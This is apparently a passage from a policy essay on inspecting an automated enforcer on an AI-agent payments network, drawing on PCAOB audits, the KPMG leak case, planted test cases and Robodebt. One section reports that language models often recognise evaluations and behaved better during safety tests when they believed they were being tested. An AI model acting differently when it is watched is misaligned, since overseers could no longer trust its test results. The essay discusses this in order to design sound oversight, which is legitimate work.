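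Inspection also seems to improve work that inspectors never look at. In *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality*, Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017) studied companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the US but shared an auditor with companies that were. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first PCAOB inspection, by more than the threat of inspection alone had achieved. So an overseer probably shouldn't rely on that threat alone. Early inspections can also find many faults. When the PCAOB first gained access to firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, it found Part I.A faults in seven of the eight audits it reviewed, according to Intelligize's *First Inspections Find Massive Holes in Chinese Audits*.

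Investors apparently trusted companies' earnings figures more once the PCAOB began inspecting their auditors. Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, measured how strongly share prices react to a given earnings surprise, since investors should react more to figures they trust. Inspections of large US audit firms began in 2003 and 2004. The reaction for these firms' clients then grew by almost 20% relative to foreign companies on US exchanges whose auditors the PCAOB did not yet inspect. Because other reforms arrived at about the same time, the study also looked at small audit firms, whose first inspections were spread over three years. The reaction grew there too as each group was inspected. Gipper and Leuz had both worked with the PCAOB, as a research fellow and an adviser respectively. The study measures investors' trust, which can be misplaced,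 as it was with triple-A ratings, so it should be read alongside studies of auditors' behaviour.

It is less clear why auditors respond. They may fear this year's inspection, or they may want a clean record because a bad one brings closer scrutiny later. *PCAOB Monitoring and Auditor Effort* (Liu and Matsuno, 2026) proposes a model to separate the two motives but has no results yet. The answer would help an overseer decide whether to inspect all operators equally or concentrate on those with poor records.

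### The paperwork objection

Inspectors mostly judge an audit from its file, so they may criticize good work that was badly recorded and miss poor work that was neatly written up. Critics have long complained that inspections add documentation without improving audits, as Gipper and colleagues note.

*Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (DeFond and Lennox, 2015) offers some evidence that inspecting auditors improves their work. When inspectors found more faults in a firm's audits of internal controls, the firm later reported more clients for having bad controls. Those clients did have bad controls, so the firms weren't merely protecting themselves by failing everyone. Audit fees also rose.

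The audit profession has a different complaint, that people read too much into the reports. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms, points out that a fault means the auditor lacked evidence, not that the company's accounts were wrong. Of the 312 audits the PCAOB reviewed in 2025, only one led to a company correcting its accounts.

The distinction is correct, but the figure is less reassuring than it looks, because PCAOB inspectors often can't tell whether a company's accounts are wrong. They can't examine the company's own books, only what the auditor kept on file and what the company has published.

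Paperwork is a bigger problem with an automated enforcer because the system can write fluent justifications with almost no effort. Reviewers should therefore decide each sampled case from the raw transactions before they see the system's reasons. They should also record separately whether the agent broke the rule and whether the system had enough evidence to conclude that it did. A suspension can be right by luck, and if many are, the system may make more mistakes in later cases.

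### How KPMG obtained the list

In 2013 the PCAOB found faults in nearly half of the KPMG audits it inspected, according to the SEC's *Six Accountants Charged with Using Leaked Confidential PCAOB Data* (2018). KPMG, one of the four largest audit firms, recruited Brian Sweet from a supervisory job at the PCAOB. The SEC alleged that Sweet downloaded confidential material before leaving and told superiors at KPMG which clients the PCAOB planned to inspect that year. Cynthia Holder, a PCAOB inspector, allegedly kept giving Sweet information and later joined KPMG. Jeffrey Wada, still at the PCAOB, then allegedly leaked inspection plans to Holder while looking for a job at KPMG.

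The SEC alleged that David Middendorf, who led audit quality at KPMG, and Thomas Whittle, who led inspections, told the others to keep quiet about having the information. Together with Sweet, Holder and another partner, David Britt, they went through the work papers for at least seven banks on the list to reduce the risk of bad findings. This lasted from 2015 until February 2017.

KPMG admitted that senior staff had obtained the PCAOB's lists of audits to inspect and had overseen the revision of work papers after the firm had issued its audit reports, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). Besides paying the penalty, KPMG had to hire an independent consultant to review its ethics controls. The SEC's order also covered cheating in training exams. Staff had shared answers, and some had changed a number in a web link to lower the pass mark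 and passed with less than 25% of answers correct. An earlier SEC order over failed audits had required some of this training.

The criminal cases ultimately failed. Britt, Holder, Sweet and Whittle pleaded guilty. In March 2019 a jury acquitted Middendorf and Wada of conspiring to defraud the SEC but convicted them of wire fraud. The judge sentenced Middendorf to a year and a day in prison and Wada to nine months, but both remained free while they appealed. Wire fraud requires a scheme to obtain property, and in 2022 an appeals court held in another case that a health agency's confidential plans for new rules were not property.

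Prosecutors then conceded that they had not shown the inspection lists to be property, because the lists had value only for regulating. They did so in a July 2023 affirmation attached to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Motion Information Statement*. The appeals court sent the two cases back for dismissal that December, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. By March 2024 the four guilty pleas had also been thrown out, according to Bloomberg Government's *One-time PCAOB, KPMG Exec Gets Her Fraud Convictions Thrown Out* (2024). Holder had by then served an eight-month prison sentence.

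KPMG's penalty had a different legal basis, a PCAOB rule that requires firms to act with integrity. The payments network should also have its own rule, because general fraud law may not cover seeking, leaking or using the overseer's selections. Its contracts should make it a breach, with a stated penalty, for anyone to do any of these.

If a firm can anticipate an inspection, the result measures how well it prepared. Suppose the overseer plans to review 1,000 of the network's 59,450 daily suspensions. About 840 of those 1,000 will be wrong. If the firm learns which 1,000 were chosen and reverses the wrong ones before the review, the sample will look perfect, but more than 98% of that day's wrong suspensions will remain in place.

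An audit firm may be able to predict which of its audits will be inspected without a leak. In *Deciphering the PCAOB Inspection Process*, Min Shen and co-authors used public records of the PCAOB's searches in companies' SEC filings. They confirmed, partly with a list of KPMG audits from the Middendorf case, that searches rose during inspections. They then built a model that used only other public data. Its predictions for a sample of audits by the four largest firms came close to the PCAOB's actual search activity, according to George Mason University's *Peeking behind the PCAOB’s curtain* (2025). Shen said random selections made prediction harder, which is a strong reason for an enforcer to select many audits at random.

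### Staff who move between the two sides

Wada allegedly acted in the hope of getting a job. Inspectors who hope to work for a firm they inspect have a reason to please it, and people often move between inspectors and audit firms in both directions. In 2019, POGO, a group that campaigns against government misconduct, looked at LinkedIn profiles and found that a large percentage of PCAOB staff had previously worked at one of the four largest audit firms.

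But hiring inspectors also seems to help audit firms improve honestly. UNC Kenan-Flagler's *Audit firms benefit from PCAOB hires* describes a study of 2,361 inspections and 104 people who moved from inspection work at the PCAOB to senior jobs at 11 large audit firms. A firm with 16 faults in an inspection hired about one more such person over the next 18 months than a firm with 9. Its results tended to improve in the year after the hire, not in the same year. Stolen lists should help at once and then go out of date, so the delay suggests that most of these people brought expertise. Hiring people from the body that writes accounting standards, who knew the rules but not the inspections, brought no such improvement.

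That study measures success by inspection results, which would also improve if former inspectors only taught firms how to satisfy inspectors. A second study, by Steve Maex and co-authors, avoids this problem. George Mason University (2024) reports its finding that clients of firms that hired former PCAOB staff had to correct their accounts less often. Maex prefers firmer safeguards to a ban on such hiring, and suggests fixed-term exchanges like the SEC's fellowships for experienced accountants.

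A ban would be especially harmful on the payments network, where qualified inspectors are already scarce. A cooling-off period, during which a former inspector may not work for the operator or the vendor, is a reasonable compromise. It makes leaking less rewarding because the operator can't hire the inspector right away. But it wouldn't stop someone from copying files before leaving, as Sweet allegedly did. The overseer's staff should therefore have to report any job talks with the operator or vendor immediately and lose access to its data the same day.

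A twelve-month wait before joining the operator would probably be long enough for overseer staff who have seen inspection selections or unpublished findings. People who come from the operator should also wait, perhaps two years, before inspecting anything they helped to build. The wait for departing staff can be fairly short if they don't know what will be inspected next, which depends on when the overseer draws its samples.

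### An inspection plan for the payments network

PCAOB inspectors can't see a company's own books, but the payments network's overseer can have much better access if the contracts grant it from the start. The same terms must bind the vendor and whoever developed the underlying model. Otherwise, the operator can truthfully say it doesn't have what the overseer wants.

| What the overseer needs | What it can check |
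|---|---|
| The exact model version behind each decision, ready to run | Whether the same case gives the same result again |
| The rules, thresholds and instructions to the model | Whether the system enforces the rules that owners agreed to |
| The full decision log, including transactions the system let through | Wrong suspensions and missed breaches |
| Every change, with its date, author and reason | Whether someone moved a threshold, and what happened next |
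| The operator's own reviews and complaints | Whether the operator already knew about an error |

The log must be hard to rewrite. Every hour, the operator's software could send the overseer a digital fingerprint of the latest entries, a short code that would no longer match the entries if anyone altered them. The overseer would draw its sample only after receiving the fingerprint, so nobody could know in advance which cases to prepare. Reworking the chosen cases afterwards, as KPMG did, would leave a mismatch. The fingerprint can't reveal a suspension that the operator never logged, so the overseer can also ask randomly chosen owners about suspensions of their agents and check that each one is in the log.

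Accredited assessors can do the first review, but the overseer should draw the samples itself. These samples must be random to measure how often the system is wrong. A random sample of 1,000 suspensions would put the share of wrong ones at 84%, give or take about two percentage points. At half an hour per case, the review would take 500 hours, or about a week's work for 13 people.

Random sampling rarely finds missed breaches, because the system lets through almost 20,000 transactions for each breach it misses. A random sample of 1,000 would have about a 5% chance of including one. The overseer therefore has to search where breaches are likely, such as among new owners or owners of previously suspended agents. If the overseer can identify the riskiest 1% of transactions, and these contain half of the missed breaches, reviewing 1,000 of them would find two or three. Breaches found this way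 help the overseer understand how offenders get through, but can't be used to estimate how many do.

The operator's own risk scores could help guide the search, but an overseer should also search where the system was confident. The PCAOB is considering a similar use of firms' internal assessments. Its chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use them to identify risky clients, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). This could save a lot of time, because firms often know which of their audits are risky. For the largest firms, the PCAOB staff's slides illustrate a base of 10 to 25 audit reviews at a lower-risk firm and 25 to 60 at a higher-risk one, with further risk-based picks on top. On the payments network, a missed breach is by definition one that the system scored as safe enough to let through, so an overseer that searched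 only where the system was unsure would never find the breaches that the system confidently passed.

The timetable has to be much faster than the PCAOB's. The report on Deloitte appeared nearly 17 months after the end of 2024, and in that time the network's system would make about 25 million wrong suspensions. Keeping faults secret for 12 months while the operator fixes them would allow another 18 million. The operator should still get a chance to comment in writing and correct mistakes, but should have only days to reply. The overseer could reasonably keep a finding secret for a week if publishing it would show fraudsters a loophole. A high rate of wrong suspensions doesn't show them one, so the overseer should publish it at once.

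### Assurance levels

Readers of an inspection report also need to know how far to trust it. Brundage and colleagues' proposal for frontier AI auditing defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) for this purpose. The proposal is meant for companies that develop the most capable AI models, so an overseer of an enforcer has to adapt the levels.

AAL-1 matches current best practice in AI and relies heavily on information from the company. At AAL-2, auditors have more access to non-public information, place less trust in the company's statements and examine the whole organisation as well as the system. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a starting point for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any deception by the company large enough to matter.

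The higher levels of access would cover model internals, training processes, records of how the company makes decisions, and interviews with staff. To protect secrets, a few auditors could read the most sensitive material on the company's premises under a strict confidentiality agreement. The payments network's overseer would have less need for some of this than a frontier developer's auditor. It can learn most of what matters to owners from decisions and outcomes, and would need the training records mainly to find out why a certain kind of honest agent keeps getting suspended.

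With the access in the table and its own samples, the overseer would be working at roughly AAL-2. The fingerprints and the questions to owners would make some kinds of deception harder but couldn't rule out every kind. For example, the operator might run a second system that quietly slows payments without suspending anyone.

Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire automatically when the conditions behind them change. On the payments network, any change to the model, its instructions or a threshold should invalidate the last published error rate and trigger a new random sample. If the operator changed something every week, the 13 reviewers would be busy all year. An operator that wanted to avoid scrutiny might then bundle many changes into one, making it harder to tell which one caused a new error. The overseer should therefore also sample at random times when nothing has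 changed.

An assurance level describes confidence in the audit, not the quality of the system. For example, an AAL-2 audit could establish very reliably that 84% of the network's suspensions are wrong.

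## Testing whether better results are real

Suppose the operator of the payments network announces that its system now makes 950 correct suspensions a day, down from 9,500, and credits deterrence. Nine out of ten offenders may have given up. But the count would also have fallen to 950 if there were still 10,000 breaches a day and an engineer had moved the threshold so that the system caught 9.5% of them instead of 95%.

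The same doubt applies to every count of faults, because the count depends on two unknown quantities:

*reported rate* = *true rate* × *share of faults that the checker catches*

If a quarter of audits are seriously faulty and inspectors catch 80% of the faulty ones, they report a rate of 20%. If they report 8% the next year, perhaps they still catch 80% but only a tenth of audits are now faulty, or perhaps a quarter are still faulty and they catch only 32% of them. Nobody can tell which from the reported rate alone. The PCAOB reported rates of 20% and 8% for the four largest US audit firms in 2024 and 2025, and people have argued since August 2026 about what the fall means.

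### The fall in 2025

The deficiency rate is the share of inspected audits in which the PCAOB found that the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. The figures up to 2023 come from *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (Ho, 2025), and the later ones from *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026).

| Inspection year | Four largest firms | All inspected firms |
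|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% | 29% |
| 2021 | 16% | 34% |
| 2022 | 26% | 40% |
| 2023 | 26% | 46% |
| 2024 | 20% | 38% |
| 2025 | 8% | 23% |

Of the four firms, Ernst & Young (EY) had the steepest fall in faulted audits. Inspectors faulted 18 of the 64 EY audits they reviewed in 2024 and 3 of 64 in 2025.

To test whether luck could explain this, we can pool all 128 EY audits from the two years, 21 of which are faulty. If nothing changed between the years, the faulty audits would be split at random between two groups of 64. The probability that exactly *k* of them are in the 2025 group is C(64, *k*) × C(64, 21 − *k*) ÷ C(128, 21), where C(*n*, *r*) is the number of ways to choose *r* things out of *n*.

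| Faulty audits in the 2025 hand | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.000244 |
| 2 | 0.000029 |
| 1 | 0.000002 |
| 0 | 0.0000001 |

The probability of three or fewer is the sum, 0.000275, or about 1 in 3,600. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives 1 in 6,000, which is what a bell-curve approximation produces. That approximation is slightly inaccurate when a count is as small as three.

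EY attracts attention because it improved most, but any of the four firms could have stood out. The chance that at least one of them would improve that much by luck is roughly 1 in 900, which is still far too low for luck to be a good explanation. The evidence that something unusual happened depends heavily on EY, though. The other three firms went from 32 faulty audits out of 191 to 17 out of 192, and luck alone would produce a fall that large between 1% and 2% of the time. These calculations also assume that inspectors chose comparable audits in both years, and they can't show what changed.

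### The case for suspicion

George Kramer, a lawyer who spent 12 years in the PCAOB's legal office, wrote the blog post and doubts that the firms improved this much. He would have expected progress to slow as the rate of faulty audits approached zero, but it sped up. If the trend from 2023 and 2024 had continued, the rate for 2025 would have been 14%, or about 36 faulty audits among the 256 reviewed, but inspectors reported 20.

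Kramer's other clues come from how the reports were published. The previous year's reports on the four firms were all dated 26 February 2025 and appeared in March with a staff study of the improvement. The new ones appeared in August 2026 without such a study. The reports on Deloitte and KPMG were dated 21 May, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. Since all four inspections belonged to the same cycle, Kramer looked for something that could have delayed two of the reports.

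A firm sees a draft of its report and has 30 days to challenge the findings with the PCAOB's board, which can change them. The firm then has another 30 days to ask the SEC for a review. While the SEC considers a challenge, the PCAOB normally has to publish the undisputed parts of the report, but it published no such version. Kramer therefore thinks it more likely that the PCAOB's board, which the SEC had mostly replaced by then, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. The board's chair, the chair's chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and neither body has announced whether these three recused themselves from EY's report.

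Kramer admits that this involves "piling one speculation on another", but thinks it even more speculative to believe that four firms transformed their work at the same time. A slowdown in PCAOB enforcement gives the suspicion some indirect support. According to Cornerstone Research's *Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) Enforcement Activity* (2026), the board completed 28 enforcement actions over audits in 2025 before its previous chair left in July, and five afterwards.

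### The case for real improvement

A rate of 8% looks less surprising next to 2020's rate of 12%. Ho and Flook (2026) point out in *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* that Deloitte had 2 faulty audits out of 53 that year. Its 3 out of 64 in 2025 was slightly worse than its own record. EY's rate has also jumped before, from 12 faulty audits out of 56 in 2021 to 25 out of 54 in 2022, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB dings EY, other big firms in new inspections*. A tougher PCAOB chair took office in 2022, so that rise is also hard to interpret. The audits may have got worse after the pandemic, or the inspectors may have become stricter.

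The timing causes more trouble for Kramer's theory. Going Concern's *The PCAOB Won’t Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms* objects that the new board members took office in 2026, after the 2025 inspections. Kramer could answer that the new board still approved the final reports, but the good results were visible before the new members arrived. In September 2025 the acting chair, George Botic, announced lower rates in early results for the six largest firms. On 1 October, EY's *Our commitment to audit quality* (2025) forecast a rate below 10%.

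EY's forecast of a rate below 10% means at most 6 faulty audits out of 64. If it reflected what the inspectors had found, the new board could have removed at most three findings, and the other 12 of the 15 that disappeared had gone before the board existed. Even a fall from 18 to 6 would happen by luck only about once in 170 times. The forecast doesn't settle how much the board did, because EY may already have been counting on winning some arguments with the inspectors. The inspectors may also have grown more cautious during 2025, while politicians were trying to abolish their employer, and nothing published so far would show whether they did.

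According to the PCAOB's *2025 Inspection Ernst & Young LLP* (2026), inspectors looked at revenue in 44 audits in 2024 and found serious faults in nine. In 2025 they looked at revenue in 42 and found serious faults in one. In both years they chose 48 audits by risk and 12 at random, and the target team chose the other four, which makes it less likely that results improved because inspectors picked easier work. They could still have chosen safer audits within the risk-based group, and the PCAOB warns that results are not necessarily comparable over time.

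EY made changes that could plausibly improve its audits. It had 22% more US audit staff in its 2025 financial year than in 2023, and moved some difficult procedures to specialised central teams. It also dropped clients. From January 2023 to June 2025 it had a net loss of 101 public companies, according to a Wall Street Journal article reposted by professorelam (2025), in *EY's AuditClean Up*. A firm that drops its most troublesome clients can lower its deficiency rate without improving its audits, and the faults may then appear in another firm's results. Dropping clients probably isn't the main reason for EY's improvement, because the other three large firms gained clients over the same period and improved too.

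Results elsewhere are mixed. Jha reports that rates also fell at smaller US firms, from 52% to 18% among those the PCAOB inspects every year. These firms have little political influence, so favouritism towards the four largest can't explain the fall. Yet the rate rose from 24% to 26% at foreign members of the global audit networks, which the PCAOB also inspects, so its inspectors had not simply stopped finding faults. They also faulted 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). A survey of audit regulators in 52 jurisdictions found that faults in audits of listed companies had become more common since 2022, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. This pattern could mean that American firms improved while others did not, or that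 the PCAOB became gentler with American firms in particular.

The improvement at EY is probably mostly real, since so much of it was visible by October 2025. The claim that inspectors' standards stayed the same throughout 2025 has much weaker support. When the PCAOB's staff published an update on the 2025 inspections in October 2026, its chair said they were still working to identify the causes of the improvement.

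### What would settle it

Kramer suggests asking for the draft reports. The audit committee of any company that EY audits can ask what changed between the draft and the final report, and the law lets EY answer. Congress could demand the same documents. This would reveal any findings that the board removed, but not those that an inspector was too nervous to write down.

Regrading old work would test the inspectors too. The PCAOB could mix EY's 64 files from 2024 with the 64 from 2025, hide the dates, and give them to people who had inspected neither set. If the graders fault about 18 of the older files and 3 of the newer ones, the audits improved, but if they fault similar numbers in each set, the inspectors changed how they graded. Audit files are full of dates, so graders might still be able to tell which year a file came from. Graders from a foreign regulator might be better because they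 would have less stake in the result.

Waiting for bad audits to be discovered won't help much, because inspections lead to corrected accounts so rarely that even a large change in audit quality would take years to show.

In the PCAOB's *Statement on the Adoption of the 2026 Budget*, a board member asked whether lower deficiency rates should justify a smaller budget and staff, given that higher rates had justified larger ones. That is fair if the rates fell because audits improved. If they fell because inspections weakened, a cut would weaken inspections further and make the next year's rate look even better. An overseer's budget shouldn't rise or fall with the number of faults it reports.

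The PCAOB also plans to look at firms' quality control systems instead of faults in particular audits, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. This may be a better way to inspect, but the new results would not be comparable with the earlier figures, and people already disagree about what the latest figure means. An overseer that changes its method should run the old and new methods on the same cases for a while, so that it can tell whether a change in results comes from the enforcer or from the new method.

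### Paying a monitor to find planted breaches

All these methods start from work whose true quality nobody knows. A planted case is a test case with a known right answer that the overseer gives to a checker without identifying it as a test. If the overseer plants 100 breaches and the checker finds 80, the overseer can use that 80% catch rate to work out the true rate of breaches from the reported rate.

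Planted cases can also give a checker a reason to look. The economist David Rahman explained how in *But Who Will Monitor the Monitor?* (2012). An owner might hire a worker and a monitor to watch the worker. Watching takes effort, and the owner can't see whether the monitor is doing it. If the worker always works, the monitor can stay at home and correctly report every day that all is well, but the worker will eventually notice that nobody is watching.

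Paying the monitor for each breach found doesn't solve this. If the threat of detection stops the worker from shirking, the monitor has nothing to find and stops looking. The monitor might also invent breaches to get paid.

Rahman's solution is for the owner to occasionally tell the worker in secret to shirk, without penalising the worker for obeying. The owner knows about these breaches in advance and the monitor doesn't, so the owner can reward the monitor for reporting exactly those breaches, which the monitor can do reliably only by watching the worker.

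The owner can arrange few breaches if the reward for finding each one is large enough. Suppose a proper look costs the monitor 10. If a breach is planted one day in 100, a reward of a little over 1,000 for finding it makes looking worthwhile. If a breach is planted one day in 1,000, the reward must exceed 10,000. The average payment per day is about 10 in both cases, so the worker can work almost all the time while the monitor still has a reason to watch.

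The weak point is secrecy, because the worker knows which days are planted and could sell that information to the monitor. The rarer the plants, the more each tip is worth. In the KPMG case, a list of coming inspections was likewise valuable enough for people to steal. The owner could also cheat by refusing to pay and denying that a case was ever planted.

Overseers can guard against the second problem fairly easily. Before each round, the payments network's overseer could list its planted cases and lodge a digital fingerprint of the list with an outside body. It would publish the list afterwards, so anyone could check that the overseer hadn't added or dropped cases after seeing the results.

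The payments network's enforcement software doesn't get bored, but its vendor decides how much to spend on keeping it accurate. The vendor could therefore receive a bonus for each planted breach the software catches. Unlike a fee for every suspension, this bonus wouldn't reward the vendor for suspending real owners' agents. Without a matching deduction for mistakes, however, the vendor could collect the bonus by making the software suspend nearly everyone.

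### Undercover tests at airports

The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security has used planted cases to test airport security, with undercover staff trying to carry forbidden items through checkpoints run by the Transportation Security Administration (TSA). In June 2015 ABC News reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests. The department reassigned the TSA's acting head and ordered new training for screeners.

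Routine statistics had not shown this. The TSA found 2,212 guns in carry-on bags in 2014, a record at the time. Like the PCAOB's deficiency rate, that count can't show how many were missed, though a reader could easily have taken it as a sign of vigilance.

The inspector general, John Roth, later told Congress that another round of tests at eight airports had also gone badly, with similar results at each. Roth blamed the equipment, the procedures and human error. The exact figures are classified. In 2017, after another round, ABC News reported a failure rate of around 80%.

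The drop from 96% to 80% may not be progress, because the public doesn't know how many tests the second figure covers or whether the testers hid the same kinds of items equally well in both rounds. An overseer can avoid this uncertainty by publishing the number of cases and by keeping part of its test equally difficult from round to round, using new cases each time. An important strength of the airport results is that they came from an office that didn't run the checkpoints and had little to gain from an easy test.

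### How many cases to plant

Suppose the overseer plants 59 breaches on the payments network and the system catches them all. If the true miss rate were 5%, the chance of catching all 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If the miss rate were higher, the chance would be lower. The overseer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 5%. With 58 cases the chance is 5.1%, so the overseer needs at least 59.

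The same calculation works for any error rate:

| Error rate to rule out | Planted cases needed, with no errors |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

A shortcut is to divide 3 by the error rate, which gives 60 for a rate of 5%.

The payments network's system actually misses 5% of breaches, so it would usually miss about three of the 59 and fail this test. Failing would mean only that the system can't show a miss rate below 5%, not that it is a bad system. To measure the rate instead of testing it against a limit, the overseer needs more cases. With 1,000 planted breaches, a tiny addition to 10 million transactions a day, the overseer would expect about 50 misses and could put the rate at 5%, give or take 1.4 percentage points.

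Detecting a large change takes far fewer plants. When the operator announces that correct suspensions have fallen from 9,500 to 950, the overseer can check its 59 plants from the same day. The system will still catch about 56 of the plants if penalties have scared offenders away, but only about six if someone has moved the threshold.

The calculation assumes that the 59 cases are independent tests. Because copies of one model make identical mistakes, 59 near-identical frauds would provide little more evidence than one. The overseer should draw the planted cases from across the kinds of breach that matter, in roughly the proportions in which they occur. It should also fix the number of cases in advance, because a clean run of 59 proves nothing if the overseer kept planting cases until it got one.

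Planted breaches don't measure false alarms, and a system could catch them all by suspending every agent. The overseer therefore has to plant innocent cases too. It needs more of these, because the system makes mistakes on only 0.5% of honest transactions. In 10,000 innocent cases, the system would make about 50 wrongful suspensions, give or take 14. To show that the stricter threshold had cut false alarms below 0.01%, the overseer would need nearly 30,000 innocent cases without a single suspension.

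Some innocent test cases should be deliberately difficult, like a florist's agent that buys twenty times its usual stock in the week before Mother's Day. The overseer should report its results on these cases separately, since they are rare in ordinary traffic and mixing them with ordinary cases would exaggerate the false alarm rate.

The network's contracts must allow these tests, or the overseer's staff would be breaking the rules, and perhaps the law, whenever they planted a fraud. The overseer should plant frauds only through its own test agents, and these should trade only with each other, so that no real owner loses money or access. Once the overseer reveals the planted frauds, the operator should remove them from its statistics.

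### When the system recognises the test

A planted case works only if the checker treats it like any other. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised laboratory emissions tests and cut emissions only during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it.

Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave leading models a mixture of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. The models did much better than guessing, though not as well as people. Models have improved a great deal since, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* says it has become more common for them to distinguish tests from real use. Anthropic and OpenAI reported in 2025 that some of their models said during safety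 tests that they were probably being tested. Experiments by both companies suggested that models behaved better when they believed this.

A system that can distinguish planted cases from real ones would usually look better in testing than it is. A bad result from planted cases is therefore more trustworthy than a good one. If the network's system catches only 12 of 59 planted breaches, it is very unlikely to do better on real ones, but if it catches all 59, the overseer still has to ask whether the planted breaches stood out from real ones.

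The overseer can check whether planted transactions are recognisable by training a separate model to pick them out of ordinary traffic of the same kind. If that model does better than chance, the enforcer might too. Test agents can often be recognised by their new accounts, round sums and trading partners that deal with nobody else. The overseer can make them more convincing by letting them trade normally for months beforehand, and by copying real past breaches with the names, amounts and times changed. A few owners might also agree to lend their established agents for tests, with compensation if something goes wrong.

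Operators can recognise tests as well. If the overseer reuses test cases, the vendor may train the next version of the system on them, perhaps without realising they were planted. The overseer should therefore discard each case after revealing it and write new ones of the same kind.

### Breaches nobody has thought of

An overseer who plants 59 breaches of known kinds learns how well the system catches those kinds. However well disguised, the planted breaches can't show whether the system would catch a fraud the overseer hasn't imagined. The better the system catches familiar frauds, the more offenders gain by inventing new ones.

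The overseer can pay outsiders to attack the network with test agents, and reward them for each new method that gets through. These attacks shouldn't count towards the miss rate, since the attackers look only for weaknesses. The next round of plants should include cases based on every method that worked.

Victims are another source of test cases, since a customer may complain or a bank may notice missing money whether or not the system caught the breach. Suppose the overseer confirms 200 breaches this way and finds that the system had caught 150 of them, or 75%, compared with 95% of planted ones. Victims notice some kinds of fraud more easily than others, so 75% isn't a fair estimate for all breaches. But a gap of 20 percentage points is too large to be due to chance, and the 50 missed breaches are the best place to start looking for what the planted cases left out.

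## Giving sanctioned parties a working appeal

The owner of a wrongly suspended agent usually knows about the mistake before the operator or the overseer does. An appeal lets the owner use that knowledge to get the penalty lifted. But a legal right of appeal can achieve very little, as happened with two automated government systems, Robodebt in Australia and MiDAS in Michigan.

Neither system used modern AI. Robodebt did simple arithmetic on tax records, and MiDAS applied fixed rules to unemployment claims. They matter here because both found breaches, ruled on them and demanded money faster than any staff could check, repeating the same flaw across thousands of cases. Anyone with a calculator could have repeated Robodebt's sum and seen what was wrong with it, an advantage that owners on the payments network would lack.

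### How Robodebt invented debts

People on Australian benefits had to report their earnings every fortnight because each payment depended on what they had earned. The tax office knew only what employers had paid each person over the year. From 2015, the Department of Human Services divided that yearly figure evenly across the fortnights and compared the result with the person's reports. If the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had undeclared income. It invited the person to disprove this and demanded repayment from anyone who didn't, as the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains.

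Suppose a student earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then earns nothing and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights of the year. The yearly total is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The student truthfully reported zero income while on benefits, but averaging makes it look as if they hid A$1,000 every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150, the student appears to have been overpaid by A$425 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the calculated debt is A$5,525, although the student owes nothing.

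Averaging is reliable only for people who earn the same amount all year. Professor Whiteford, who analysed the data for the later Royal Commission, warned about the method in 2017 but thought "they can't possibly have done that", according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken robodebt debts*. The department had already compared averaged debts with manually calculated ones in 2014, and just over 95% differed, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the report*, an official digest of the Royal Commission's findings. Some may have differed only slightly, but nobody should have treated an average as proof after that result.

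The department could legally have obtained fortnightly pay records itself, but it left that work to the recipients. Because the scheme reached back to the 2010–11 tax year, they might need evidence about jobs they had left years before. The department also hired debt collectors on commission. Two young men caught up in the scheme died by suicide, and the Royal Commission heard from their mothers.

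### Winning an appeal without changing the system

Some recipients did appeal, and won. On 8 March 2017 a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, ruled that averaged income could not prove a debt and told the department to recalculate the recipient's debt from real pay records. The department's lawyers found no legal error in the ruling. The department did not appeal, but it kept averaging everyone else's income.

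It could do this partly because the tribunal didn't publish such rulings. The department didn't mention them to other applicants or to other tribunal members, so they had to work out the same legal point again. In 2018 the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, dropped an appeal that would have made the question public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the Department of Human Services' internal reviews, admitted to the Royal Commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling against the scheme.

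The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, should have been able to see the pattern. The office opened an inquiry in January 2017 after receiving many complaints, and asked for documents, including legal advice. The department withheld some of them, according to the office's *Ombudsman gives evidence at Robodebt Royal Commission* (2023). Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, knew about legal advice from 2014 that averaging might be unlawful. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Wilson had engaged in corrupt conduct by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman. It didn't refer Wilson to prosecutors because key admissions from its investigation aren't admissible in a criminal trial.

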